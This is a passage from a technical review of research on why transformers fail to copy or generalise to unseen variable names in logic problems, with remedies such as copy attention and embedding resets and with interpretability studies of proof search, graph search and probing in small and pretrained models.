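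In another problem, U was one of the five facts given at the start, so the answer required no deduction. The network left U out when it copied the list of facts, and again answered "no". Most of the errors are "no" answers to provable queries.

### Why copying a new name is hard

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) showed in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that transformers have much more trouble with new symbols when they have to output them than when they only have to read them.

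Template tasks are built from templates, which are patterns with placeholders. Substituting symbols for the placeholders gives the training examples. In the simplest task, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1, so the network has to tell whether two symbols are the same. After training on strings such as AA and AB, it should also label CC and CD correctly.

For tasks like this, where the answer is a number, they prove that a transformer can learn to handle symbols it has never seen. With n training examples, its error is at most

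C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ),

where δ is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails and C depends on the task. The diversity ρ is one divided by the chance that the most common symbol turns up in an example. If the problems of Lazić and colleagues contain 12.5 names on average, ρ is 12 for the smallest set of names and 768 for the largest, which makes the second term eight times smaller.

Transformers can generalise to symbols never seen in training because attention compares tokens with one another. The tokens match in AA but not in AB, and a transformer trained on these pairs can apply the same comparison to CC and CD. An ordinary fully connected network receives only the symbol at each position, and CC shares no symbol with AA or AB. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such networks fail on new symbols however much training data they get.

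The theorem does not carry over directly to Horn problems. It applies to a very wide one-layer network in which only the last layer is trained, and it assumes many examples of each template. Horn problems with 20 predicates have far more possible structures than any training set could cover. Still, the theorem is about answers like a direct "yes" or "no", not about traces, which have to contain the new names. Traces helped with new generators and deeper proofs, but having to write the new names makes them harder to produce here.

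#### The copying task

To isolate this difficulty, Boix-Adserà and colleagues use a task where the input is one token and the correct output is the same token. Their network has a single attention layer and uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. Because the input has only one token, that token gets all the attention weight. The network multiplies the token's vector w by a matrix M and takes the dot product of the result with every token's vector, so the score for copying the token is w·Mw.

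Early in training, examples that require copying A add a multiple of the matrix w_A w_Aᵀ to M. This raises A's copying score in proportion to (w_A·w_A)², and an unseen token U's score in proportion to (w_U·w_A)². Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the increase for U is close to zero. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, progress on unseen tokens vanishes as the number of entries grows. In their experiments, networks whose vectors had more entries also did worse at copying.

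The same reasoning suggests why a larger set of names helps. For random vectors of length one with d entries, (w_U·w_A)² is 1/d on average. After equal training on n names, the copying score has risen in proportion to n/d for an unseen name and 1 + (n − 1)/d for a familiar one. With 1,024 entries, the increase for an unseen name is about 13% of that for a familiar one if n is 150, 37% if n is 600, 70% if n is 2,400 and 90% if n is 9,600. This estimate is rough because it ignores the other layers and assumes that the vectors stay random.

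Adding a trainable number b to each attention head solves the copying task. The head then uses M + bI in place of M, where I is the identity matrix, so b adds the same amount to the copying score of every token whose embedding has length one. Training on the names in A raises b, which improves copying of the unseen names in U just as much.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also add a similar number to the step that computes the attention weights. On several template tasks, these changes cut the training data needed by about a factor of ten. They did not harm ordinary language modelling. In a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights, adding 288 numbers lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.83 to 16.40 on a large set of Wikipedia articles.

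#### Learning not to write a token

Training also discourages the network from writing unseen tokens, because raising the probability of the correct next token lowers the probabilities of others. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) describes how, when another token is correct, training pushes the stored vectors of rare tokens away from the vector that the network has just computed. A held-out token is never correct during training, so training only pushes its vector away.

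### How the vectors of unseen names become alike

Lazić and colleagues add a second explanation, which matters when a problem has several unseen names. Training pushes all unseen tokens away from the same vectors, so their own vectors become increasingly alike.

Let W_i be the unembedding of an unseen token i, φ the vector from the network's last layer, and p_i the probability that the network gives to token i. A step of gradient descent changes W_i to

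(1 − λη)W_i − η·average(p_i φ),

where the average runs over the training examples. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and λ is the strength of weight decay. For a second unseen token j, let D be the difference W_j − W_i. Subtracting the two updates gives

new D = (1 − λη)D − η·average((p_j − p_i)φ).

The two probabilities differ only because the two vectors differ. By the mean value theorem, p_j − p_i equals p̃(φ·D) for some p̃ between p_i and p_j. Suppose φ is never longer than r, and let p be the highest probability that the network gives to either token on any training example. The last term is then at most ηr²p times as long as D, so

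length of new D ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × length of D.

The distance between the vectors therefore shrinks whenever r²p is less than λ. Many transformers apply layer normalisation to the last layer's output, which keeps r bounded by rescaling the output to a roughly fixed length. As the network learns that the unseen tokens never occur, p approaches zero.

For example, if η = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and r²p = 0.002, the factor is 1 − 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.9992 per step, so at most about 2% of the original distance remains after 5,000 steps.

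Unseen tokens become harder to tell apart when the angles between their vectors shrink. Weight decay alone does not cause this, because it shrinks all vectors by the same factor, which reduces the distances between them but leaves the angles unchanged. The angles shrink because training also pushes the unseen tokens' vectors in a shared direction, away from φ. Weight decay reduces the differences between the vectors, while this push keeps renewing the part they share.

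Lazić and colleagues measured the angles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In their trained networks, unseen tokens were much more similar to one another than familiar tokens were, an effect they call a collapse. Layer normalisation and stronger weight decay both increased it. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) earlier predicted and confirmed a related "Minority Collapse" in classifiers trained on far fewer examples of some classes than of others.

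#### What collapse does to a logic problem

These networks use the same vector to read a token and to write it, so collapse affects both. When reading, the rule "if U1 then U2" becomes nearly the same as "if U2 then U1", so a search for rules with the premise U1 also matches rules with the premise U2.

On the writing side, suppose the network tries to write U1 by adding s times its vector to the output, and that all vectors have length one. If the cosine similarity of U1 and U2 is c, then U1 scores s and U2 scores sc. Between the two, the probability of U1 is

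1 / (1 + exp(−s(1 − c))).

With s = 20, this is almost exactly 100% if the vectors are perpendicular, 88% if c is 0.9 and 55% if c is 0.99.

With separate vectors for reading and writing, the reading vector of an unseen token would receive no gradient. Weight decay might shorten it, but its direction would stay random and distinct. If the token has one shared vector instead, that vector receives gradients only from the output, and these can change its direction. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that shared vectors resemble the writing vectors more than the reading vectors of comparable models that keep the two separate, because gradients from the output dominate early in training.

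### Copy attention, frozen vectors and resets

Lazić and colleagues combined several remedies. Their copy attention is a variant of the extra parameter from Boix-Adserà and colleagues. It adds attention heads whose result goes straight to the output. An ordinary head averages processed versions of the tokens it attends to, whereas a copy head averages their original embeddings. If a copy head puts nearly all its weight on U, it adds U's own vector to the output, so the output matches U best. Because the copy heads are separate, the network can still use its other layers to produce anything that is not a copy.

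The other remedies concern the stored vectors. Freezing keeps every vector at its random starting value, so they stay nearly perpendicular to one another. Active forgetting replaces all of them with new random vectors at regular intervals. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) had shown that such resets help networks handle unseen tokens, and had introduced a version that stops partway through training.

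| Token vectors during training | Standard network | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable | Fails with one or all names unseen | Handles one unseen name after training on 9,600 names; fails if all names are unseen |
| Frozen | Handles unseen names | Handles them more accurately, or after training on fewer names |
| Reset every 100 steps | Handles unseen names if training used enough different ones | Handles unseen names |
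| Reset every 100 steps, for the first 10,000 steps only | Fails once the resets stop | Handles unseen names unless training used only 150 |

Copy attention alone is thus not enough when all names are unseen, even with 9,600 names in training. Early in training, the copy-attention networks with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 names all copied the query correctly when it was the one unseen name, but only the network with 9,600 names could still do so at the end.

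Anand and colleagues found the same rise and fall in several other tasks. In one, a small BERT-style network received a sentence such as "dog is happy" with the query "dog" and had to fill in "happy dog dog". Early in training, it could do this for words with new random vectors, but it later lost the ability. With resets every 1,000 steps, it became nearly perfect. The network has to write the new words in this task, although it has only two to choose from, so Lazić and colleagues are not quite right that this earlier work did not consider tasks that require copying symbols.

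#### The cost of freezing

Keeping the vectors random does no harm on logic problems, because the names have no meaning. In ordinary language, the vector for "dog" can usefully store information about dogs. When Lazić and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 16 layers on C4, a large collection of web text, freezing the vectors made the networks' predictions considerably worse. Copy attention made them slightly better, especially in small networks and early in training.

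Permanent resets have the same drawback as freezing. Anand and colleagues designed temporary resets to avoid it, because the network can store information about common words again once the resets stop. Temporary resets worked without copy attention in their tasks but not in the logic problems, so combining them with copy attention looks like the most practical of these remedies for a general-purpose model. Nobody has yet shown that the combination works at the scale of such a model.

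#### Networks designed to ignore names

Another approach builds the interchangeability of names into the network. Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, gave every variable a vector with two parts. The first part is learned and shared by all variables, and marks them as variables. The second is random and is redrawn at every training step, so the network can use it only to tell variables apart, and adding a new variable requires only a new random part.

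An encoder-decoder was trained to find truth values that satisfy a propositional formula. The training formulas had at most five variables and a length of at most 35. The network found a correct solution for 77.7% of the test formulas, which had up to ten variables and a length of up to 50.

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, reached 95.1% on the same test with a design that uses no randomness. The network processes one version of the formula for each variable. In the version for A, one marker replaces A and another replaces every other variable, so "A and (B or C)" becomes "this and (other or other)". The network applies the same weights to every version and exchanges information between versions by averaging. Renaming the variables only changes the order of the versions. Işık and Li prove that the output therefore stays the same apart from the new names.

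This test combines new names with more variables per formula and greater length, so the score does not measure the effect of names alone. A standard transformer trained on formulas with ten variables also did worse than the new design, which suggests that ignoring names helps even when none are new.

Another experiment by Işık and Li supports this. They renamed the variables in the training data so that the names always first appeared in the same order in the solution. The accuracy of a standard transformer on ordinary formulas fell from 95.6% to 41.6%, although it had seen every name. Renaming the variables at random during training brought it back to 93.9%. Random renaming is therefore a simple way to stop a network from relying on particular names. However, the logic problems of Lazić and colleagues already used random names, and their standard network still failed on unseen tokens.

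Işık and Li's design gets slower as variables are added, because each variable needs its own version of the text. With ten variables, a formula took 5.1 milliseconds instead of 3.4, but hundreds of variables would take too much computation. Işık and Li expect it to work in decoder-only models too, but they tested it only in encoder-decoders.

### How much collapse explains

Lazić and colleagues claim that collapse plays a crucial role and explains at least part of the failure when all names are unseen. There is good evidence that collapse occurs, but it is less clear how it comes about and how much of the failure it causes.

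#### Collapse without weight decay

Unseen tokens also became much more similar to each other than familiar ones did in networks trained with λ = 0. With λ = 0, the contraction factor is 1 + ηr²p, which is greater than one, so the lemma no longer implies shrinking.

The lemma is looser than necessary because its derivation allows for the φ term pushing the two vectors apart. This term equals −η·average(p̃φ(φ·D)), which reduces the part of D that lies along φ, at least if the steps are small. Plain gradient descent would therefore bring unseen tokens somewhat closer together even without weight decay. But the effect shrinks as p approaches zero, so it may not be large.

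Weight decay may also have contributed little in the main experiments. The highest learning rate there was 0.0001 and λ was 0.001. If the optimiser multiplies the two, as in the lemma, 50,000 steps of decay reduce the distance between two vectors by at most 0.5%. (Some implementations apply λ without the learning rate, which would make the decay far stronger.)

The optimiser is a more promising explanation. The lemma applies to plain gradient descent, but Lazić and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. The weights for a token with tiny gradients can therefore change about as fast as those for any other token.

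In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) explain why Adam makes token vectors drift together in one direction. Under plain gradient descent, the updates of all tokens add up to zero, so the average vector never moves. Adam divides each token's update by a different amount, which enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so the sum is no longer zero. In a language model with 125 million weights, the average vector ended up 0.67 times as long as a typical token's vector. When they made Adam use the same divisor for all tokens, the figure fell to 0.01.

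Drift can raise the cosine similarity between vectors without bringing them closer together. If perpendicular vectors of length one all move three units in a shared direction at right angles to them, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9, but the distances between them stay the same. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk studied rare words in ordinary text, not unseen names in logic problems, so drift is a likely explanation that nobody has tested on the logic networks.

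#### Success with collapsed vectors

The copy-attention networks with temporary resets handled problems with only unseen names, although the cosine similarity of those names had risen to about 0.9 by the end. Lazić and colleagues suggest that these networks' attention is sharp enough to distinguish the names anyway. This is possible according to the formula for writing U1, since with c = 0.9, raising s from 20 to 60 raises the probability of U1 from 88% to 99.8%.

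The test with one unseen name supports the same conclusion. To write that name, the network has to rank it above 99 other held-out tokens, and a network with trainable vectors, copy attention and 9,600 training names did so. If its vectors for unseen names had collapsed as they did elsewhere, its failure with several unseen names was probably more a problem of reading them than of writing them.

#### Failure with distinct vectors

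Anand and colleagues tested networks on new random vectors, which are as distinct as the vectors at the start of training. Networks trained in the standard way failed on these too. The vectors of familiar words had moved far from their starting values, so the later layers had not learned to process anything like the random vectors. Increasing weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference.

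Anand and colleagues had models complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where X was an unseen token and Y and Z were letters. The correct answer, Z, is familiar, so the model does not have to write an unseen token. It also cannot confuse X with another unseen token, because there is only one. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred Z to Y, with 0.5 as the chance level. Pythia-1.4B, a decoder trained on ordinary text, improved early in training and then fell below chance, while its accuracy with letters in all three places became nearly perfect.

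GPT-2 large scored 0.02 with an unseen X. Anand and colleagues then trained it for another 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step and restoring the original vectors afterwards. Its score rose to 0.927, while its score with letters barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.923. Further training without the random vectors left the score with an unseen X well below chance.

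This failure seems to occur because the network's layers depend on vectors of a familiar kind, which an unseen token lacks. Neither copying nor collapse can explain it. Freezing and resetting also solve this problem, because they train the network on random vectors. Their success with logic problems therefore does not show that collapse caused the failure on those problems.

When Lazić and colleagues froze or reset only the vectors of the predicate names, the networks generalised worse than when they did so for all tokens. This is hard to explain by collapse alone, because if similar name vectors were the only problem, freezing or resetting those vectors should have been enough. The researchers say the result needs further investigation.

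### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Its developers left 99 of them unused for others to use later. The models use the same vector for a token as input and as output. Lazić and colleagues compared the unused tokens with 100 randomly chosen ordinary ones in the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests.

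| Model size (weights) | Entries per vector | Mean similarity, unused tokens | Mean similarity, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are more alike than ordinary ones at every model size, but they come close to sharing a single direction only in the smallest model. A similarity of 0.24 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, so the vectors are still easy to tell apart. The unused tokens' similarity was slightly lower after instruction tuning at all four sizes. Tuning did make some rarely used tokens, such as HTML tags, more alike, but Lazić and colleagues doubt that this does much harm.

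They also trained the smallest model further on logic problems, using 80 names of one kind at a time. With English adjectives or letters as names, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps. With unused tokens, it took about 5,000. Collapse may well be part of the reason, but the model had also never processed the unused tokens, whereas it had been trained on a great deal of text with letters as variable names. Giving the unused tokens new random vectors before the extra training would help separate the two explanations. There is also no comparison between kinds of name for the larger models, where the collapse is much weaker.

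### Names made of several tokens

Users rarely type a token that was absent from a language model's training data. A new variable name such as "mork" usually consists of familiar tokens, which have trained vectors and which the model has output many times. So neither collapse nor a learned bias against outputting unseen tokens should cause trouble.

Lazić and colleagues made a small preliminary study of this case. They used the 26 letters as tokens and generated up to 1,000 names of each length, with letter sequences that resemble English words. They used half the names for training and half for testing. The four sets of training problems had names of up to two, three, four and five letters, respectively.

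The networks did well on new names of the lengths they had trained on. Accuracy fell when the names were just one letter longer, and the errors depended on the training length:

- Networks trained on names of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer names short. A network used to three letters might write "mork" as "mor". The others did this less often.
- Networks trained on names of up to four or five letters did worse on the longer names when the query began like another name in the problem.
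- With names of five or six letters, networks sometimes got stuck and repeated the same symbols over and over.

Variable names that begin with the same letters are harder to copy because the letters already written do not determine the next one. If a problem contains both "plane" and "plant", a network that has written "plan" has to keep track of which name it is copying. Lazić and colleagues suspect that its internal vectors for the two names become too similar.

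New names of this type therefore require length generalisation again, this time within a single name. Lazić and colleagues point out that variable names in typical mathematics datasets are short and unlikely to need more than three tokens, so language models may have had little training on longer ones. In tests, large released models have cut names short in a similar way.

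## What the inside of the network shows

Different procedures can produce the same answers on familiar problems, so accuracy alone is rarely enough to explain why a network fails on unfamiliar ones. Inspecting the network's internals can sometimes reveal which procedure it uses, and this suggests which problems it will fail on. Probing trains a simple classifier on the network's hidden states to predict a property of the problem, such as whether the query is provable. A causal intervention changes some hidden states or attention weights while the network runs and measures how the output changes.

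### A three-layer network with two chains

In *A Implies B* (2024), Hong and colleagues trained small decoders on problems like this one:

- Rules: if K then D; if V then E; if D or E then A; if P then T; if T then S.
- Facts: K and P are true, V is false.
- Query: A.

The rules about P, T and S form a linear chain. The other three rules form a chain with a logical operator, either "or" or "and". The query is the last variable of one of the chains, and the network has to write a shortest proof. In this example, the proof is that K is true, so D is true, so A is true. The task is close to a Horn problem, because "if D or E then A" is equivalent to the two rules "if D then A" and "if E then A". It differs in that facts can also be false and "undetermined" is a possible answer.

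Hong and colleagues focus on the first word of the proof, because the network has to do most of its planning before writing that word. For the query S, the correct first word is P. For the query A, it is K, the true fact that is enough to prove A. With "and" instead of "or", it would be V, the false fact that blocks the proof.

The smallest network that solved every test problem has three layers with three attention heads each, and no feed-forward networks. For the linear chain, the first two layers find the answer. When the query is S, a linear probe on the hidden state at the query's position after layer 2 identifies P in over 97% of new problems. Layer 3 only passes this answer to the position where the proof begins, with over 90% of its attention on the query.

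The network uses all three layers for the chain with the operator. At the position where the proof begins, the hidden state after layer 2 indicates a true variable if the operator is "or" and a false one if it is "and". In the example, this variable could be K or P. Two of the heads in layer 3 attend to the rules and supply the chain's starting variables, K and V. Only K fits both signals. Hong and colleagues note that matching them would be enough to find the right word, but they have not fully confirmed that the network does this.

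Layer 2 also signals which chain the query belongs to. Hong and colleagues averaged its attention output at the query over 1,000 problems about the linear chain. When they subtracted this average vector in other problems about the linear chain, the network wrote the correct first word for the chain with the operator instead. When they added it in problems about the chain with the operator, layer 3 put over 95% of its attention on the query, but the network usually named the wrong variable. This was probably because layer 2 had not identified the start of the linear chain in those problems. Probes trained to find it there were right at most 32.7% of the time, no better than picking one of the three facts at random.

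A further intervention took the hidden state after layer 2, at the position where the proof begins, and replaced it with the one from the same problem with the operator flipped. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. If layer 3 had no other source of information about the operator, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%, because flipping the operator changes the correct word only when the two starting facts differ, which is half the time. Layer 3 therefore probably gets some information about the operator directly from the rules.

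Hong and colleagues tested this network only on problems from its training distribution, with the same two chains, the same lengths and the same 80 variable names. The rules and facts come in random order, but each section always has the same number of tokens, so the network could rely on fixed positions, which would shift if a problem had one more rule.

### Four groups of heads in pretrained models

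Hong and colleagues also examined Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B on a shorter version of the task, after showing them four or six solved examples. A typical problem has the rules "if A or B then C" and "if D then E", with A and D true and B false. On "or" problems alone, Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 83% of the time. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on the full task.

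Their main intervention, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ only in the query. If the query is C, the proof should begin with A, and if it is E, with D. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced on the second. If the model's preference moved from A towards D, that head helps to select the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads stood out, which fall into four groups:

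1. Rule-locating heads find the rule that has the query as its conclusion. On average, the clearest example puts over 85% of its attention on that conclusion.
2. Mover heads carry this information from the query to the position where the answer begins.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact. One of them puts about 60% of its attention on the right sentence.
4. Decision heads select the variable to write, with about 80% of one head's attention on the correct token.

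To check whether these heads are sufficient, Hong and colleagues let the 13 run normally from the query onwards and fixed all the other heads to their outputs on the other prompt. The model's preference for the right word kept 94% of its usual strength. When they also fixed one of the four groups, at most 17% remained, and in three of the four cases the model preferred the wrong word. The test covers only the part of the computation that depends on the query, because both prompts contain the same rules and facts, and the fixed heads could still contribute whatever they normally compute from these.

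Swapping the order of the two rules in the prompt leaves the answer unchanged, but it should disturb a head that finds a rule by its position. The swap had the largest effect on the rule-locating heads. Swapping the truth values in the facts mainly affected the fact-processing heads.

The other two models have the same four groups. Gemma-2-27B also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and some of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly rather than through the decision heads. In all three models, most of the relevant processing starts only after the query appears, as expected with a causal mask when the question comes last.

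The models had presumably never trained on this exact template, but the prompt contains solved examples of it, and the proofs use a single rule. Hong and colleagues list longer chains and the analysis of errors as future work, but they report that when the models got an "or" problem wrong, the first word they wrote was already wrong, for example B when only A is true. The mistake therefore occurs before the model writes anything, but it is not known which of the four groups causes it.

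### Graph search as proof search

When every rule has one premise, solving a Horn problem means finding a path, as in Ma and Sojoudi's graph search, because each proof step needs only the statement that the previous step proved. When a rule has two premises, both must be established before it applies, so the proof is a tree.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths in directed graphs without cycles. The input lists the graph's edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and the network must output the next vertex on a path to the goal. The goal is always reachable, so the network never has to recognise an unprovable query.

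They measure difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In one example, "Alice is a mammal" leads to "Alice has fur" and then to "Alice sheds", but also to "Alice is warm-blooded" and then to "Alice can shiver". If the goal is to prove that Alice can shiver, both first steps look equally good until the network checks what follows them, so the lookahead is 2. Networks trained on sentences like these behaved much like networks trained on lists of numbered vertices.

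#### The effect of the training graphs

The main networks have six layers with one head each and no causal mask. Saparov and colleagues trained them on 883 million graphs with up to 41 vertices, from three generators. Random graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer, just as deep proofs do among random Horn problems. Star graphs consist of chains leading away from the start. Each lookahead is equally common among balanced graphs, which also have extra vertices and arrows that make shortcuts useless. Without these, for example, the start would be the only vertex with no arrow leading to it.

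| Training graphs | Results on new graphs |
|---|---|
| Random | Low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including 5, which occurs in training |
| Star | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on random ones |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Nearly perfect on all three types |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Also works at 13 and 14, but not beyond |

The last row is the clearest test of length generalisation. That network fails at a lookahead of 15, but a network of the same size handled lookaheads up to 20 after training on them, so a shortage of layers cannot explain the failure.

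#### Merging sets of reachable vertices

Saparov and colleagues found that the successful networks search from every vertex at once. At each vertex's position, the network stores the set of vertices reachable from that vertex. Each layer uses attention to find a vertex at the edge of this set and adds that vertex's own set to it.

On a chain of arrows from A to B, from B to C and so on up to I, the set stored for A could grow like this:

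| After layer | Set stored for A | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 2 |
| 3 | A to E | 4 |
| 4 | A to I | 8 |

In layer 3, the set for A ends at C. The set for C already contains C, D and E, so merging the two sets extends A's reach from two steps to four. The sets for all the other vertices expand at the same time, which gives the same doubling as in Ma and Sojoudi's proof. The network can also work backwards and store the vertices that lead to each vertex.

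To identify this procedure, Saparov and colleagues changed one attention weight at a time, either to zero or to the largest value in its row, and recorded which changes affected the output or important later attention steps. For each important weight, they then replaced a vertex name or removed a position vector in the input to find out what the weight depended on. From these results they reconstructed how information flowed from the input to the answer. They analysed 2,000 graphs, 100 at each lookahead from 1 to 20, and found an unbroken series of merges for almost all examples in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. They say the networks may also use other procedures on some graphs.

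The merges were often smaller than they could have been. A vertex whose set could have doubled sometimes took in a smaller set instead. Saparov and colleagues point out that training does not push the network towards larger merges, because six layers are more than it needs. They say the network trained up to lookahead 12 fails soon after 14 because it learned merges that were large enough for its training graphs, but not as large as possible. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by enlarging the merges and checking whether the network then handled larger lookaheads.

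These experiments also identified merging only in networks without a causal mask. With a mask, a decoder would have to do some of the merging at later positions, and the experiments do not show whether it learns to do so.

#### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

For larger graphs, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 236 million balanced graphs, with 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. The share of networks that reached 99.5% accuracy in training fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. These networks failed to learn their training problems, whereas the network that failed at lookahead 15 had learned its training problems but could not generalise beyond them.

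Larger networks did not solve this. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, they reached an intermediate level of performance sooner, but the amount of training needed for the full solution did not clearly depend on network size. Decoder-only networks with rotary position encodings had the same difficulties with larger graphs, and increasing the size of these networks did not help.

Writing intermediate steps made the task easier, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. In one version, the network continued the trace of a depth-first search. Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but larger graphs took more training. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation. In another version, the network first selected a visited vertex that still had an unvisited neighbour, then named that neighbour. This version also became harder to learn as graphs grew, and larger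 networks did not help.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve search with standard training. Their evidence is too limited to support this, since they tested only small networks and acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. They also varied network size mainly by widening the vectors. Vompa and Tammet later got large gains from adding layers, but only when they trained direct answers together with traces. The two results are compatible if the main obstacle is the training signal rather than network size.

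### Information that a probe finds and the answer does not show

A language model can contain information about whether a conclusion is valid and still give the same answer every time. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a possible conclusion in ordinary English and asked whether the conclusion follows. The 600 valid examples came from 30 proof structures, each applied to 20 topics. The 600 invalid examples each changed a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as adding "not". The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so it got half right.

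A linear probe on the same model's hidden states reached an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

#### How much of the signal is deduction

Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a proof structure they had left out of its training, so it could not succeed by memorising structures. They found that a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82 with the premises removed and 0.83 with premises from another problem, so much of the signal comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds on its own.

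The score of a probe that had only the conclusion depended heavily on the type of edit. It reached 0.93 for negated conclusions but only 0.59 when the edit swapped the roles of two things and kept the words the same. On these swapped sentences, the probe with the premises reached 0.92. That is good evidence that the model relates the conclusion to the premises, but there were only 46 such sentences. In the main set, 527 of the 600 edits added or removed a negation, so the high overall score is weak evidence that the model carried out the 8 to 16 steps of the proofs.

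#### A misplaced threshold

The model's output scores still carried information about the correct answer. The "yes" score minus the "no" score had an AUC of 0.89 by itself, but it was positive in every case, so the model always chose "yes". Moving the threshold to a value fitted on the other proof structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four solved examples in the prompt raised it to about the same level, mostly by shifting the scores towards the threshold. Letting the model reason in writing gave 90%, which suggests that the written steps add some computation.

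Villuri and colleagues compared five open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters under different wordings of the question. When the answer labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steeply as the scores moved away from the threshold. The gap between probe and answer was mostly confined to the smallest model. Qwen3-4B got 93% right without correction. The 8-billion-parameter model got 85%, partly because 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". With labels such as "A" and "B", the larger models' scores were sometimes reversed, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

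#### Why a probe does not show use

A probe has its own trained weights, so it can pick out information that the network's later layers ignore. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* found that probes could decode several properties, including nesting depth, from transformers trained on bracket sequences, but that the effects of intervening on them differed from property to property.

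A network that always gives the same answer can still retain information about which answer is correct. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example in which the score for one answer is always 0, and the score for the other is −1 or −2 depending on which answer is correct. The network always gives the first answer, but the correct one can be read from its scores every time. Qwen3-0.6B shows the same pattern less perfectly.

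Interventions can show whether the information probes find affects the model's answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" almost every time to questions about chains of relations, such as what is in front of what, although probes could decode the correct answers on short chains. In the related Qwen3-8B, four selected heads clearly contributed to the answer. Disabling them removed about 40% of the part of the output that depended on the particular problem, while disabling random heads removed at most 3%.

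A failed probe is also inconclusive. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that low accuracy may mean either that the information is missing or that a linear classifier cannot access it.

### Whether the mechanisms explain failures on longer chains

If longer chains only made a network worse at expressing its answer, a probe should still find the right answer in the hidden states. Villuri and colleagues tested something similar with Qwen3-0.6B, using prompts that described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. The model again always answered "yes". The incorrect positions were the correct ones from other examples, so the proposed position alone did not show whether it was correct. The probe's AUC was 0.70 with two or three moves but only 0.58, hardly better than guessing, with four to six. A better threshold could therefore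 recover very little on the longer paths, because the model had mostly not worked out the answer, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

For planning tasks, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compared probes of models' hidden states with the models' own judgements of whether a proposed answer was valid. In 32% of all cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, and in another 18% both were wrong. Better prompts might help with the 32%, but fixing the other 18% probably requires better computation.

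Of the mechanisms in this section, only the merging of reachable sets has been tested beyond the training range and has a proposed explanation for its failure there. The procedure could handle greater depth than the network did, so the limit seems to come from the version that training produced. That would fit the later claim that further training can extend the depth a model handles. But the explanation covers only rules with one premise, in networks without a causal mask. The attention heads that Hong and colleagues found show how models solve short problems, but it is unknown whether the same heads fail on longer ones or other parts of the model take over.

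## Further training of pretrained models, tested on longer proofs

Pretrained language models have already processed a lot of logic, mathematics and code, so further training can build on abilities that a small network would have to learn from scratch. Two groups trained such models on logic problems in 2026 and tested them on longer proofs, with results that seem to conflict. In one study, models that produced reasoning traces did far worse on the problems with the deepest proofs than models that answered directly. In the other, models learned to solve problems with increasingly deep proofs by writing out their reasoning.

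### The PITA statements

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan built the PITA collection for *Boule or Baguette?*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper. Each PITA problem is a single formula, with no separate facts, rules or query, and the model has to decide whether it is true for all truth values of its variables. For example, "if p then (p or q)" is always true, but "if p then q" counts as false because it is only sometimes true.

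The collection has four families:

| Family | Number of statements | What they contain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.6 million | "And", "or" and "if … then", with up to three variables | If p then (p or q): true |
| Imply | 11 million | Only "if … then" | If p then (if q then p): true |
| Or | 8.7 million | One variable, then a list joined by "or" | If p then (q or r or p): true |
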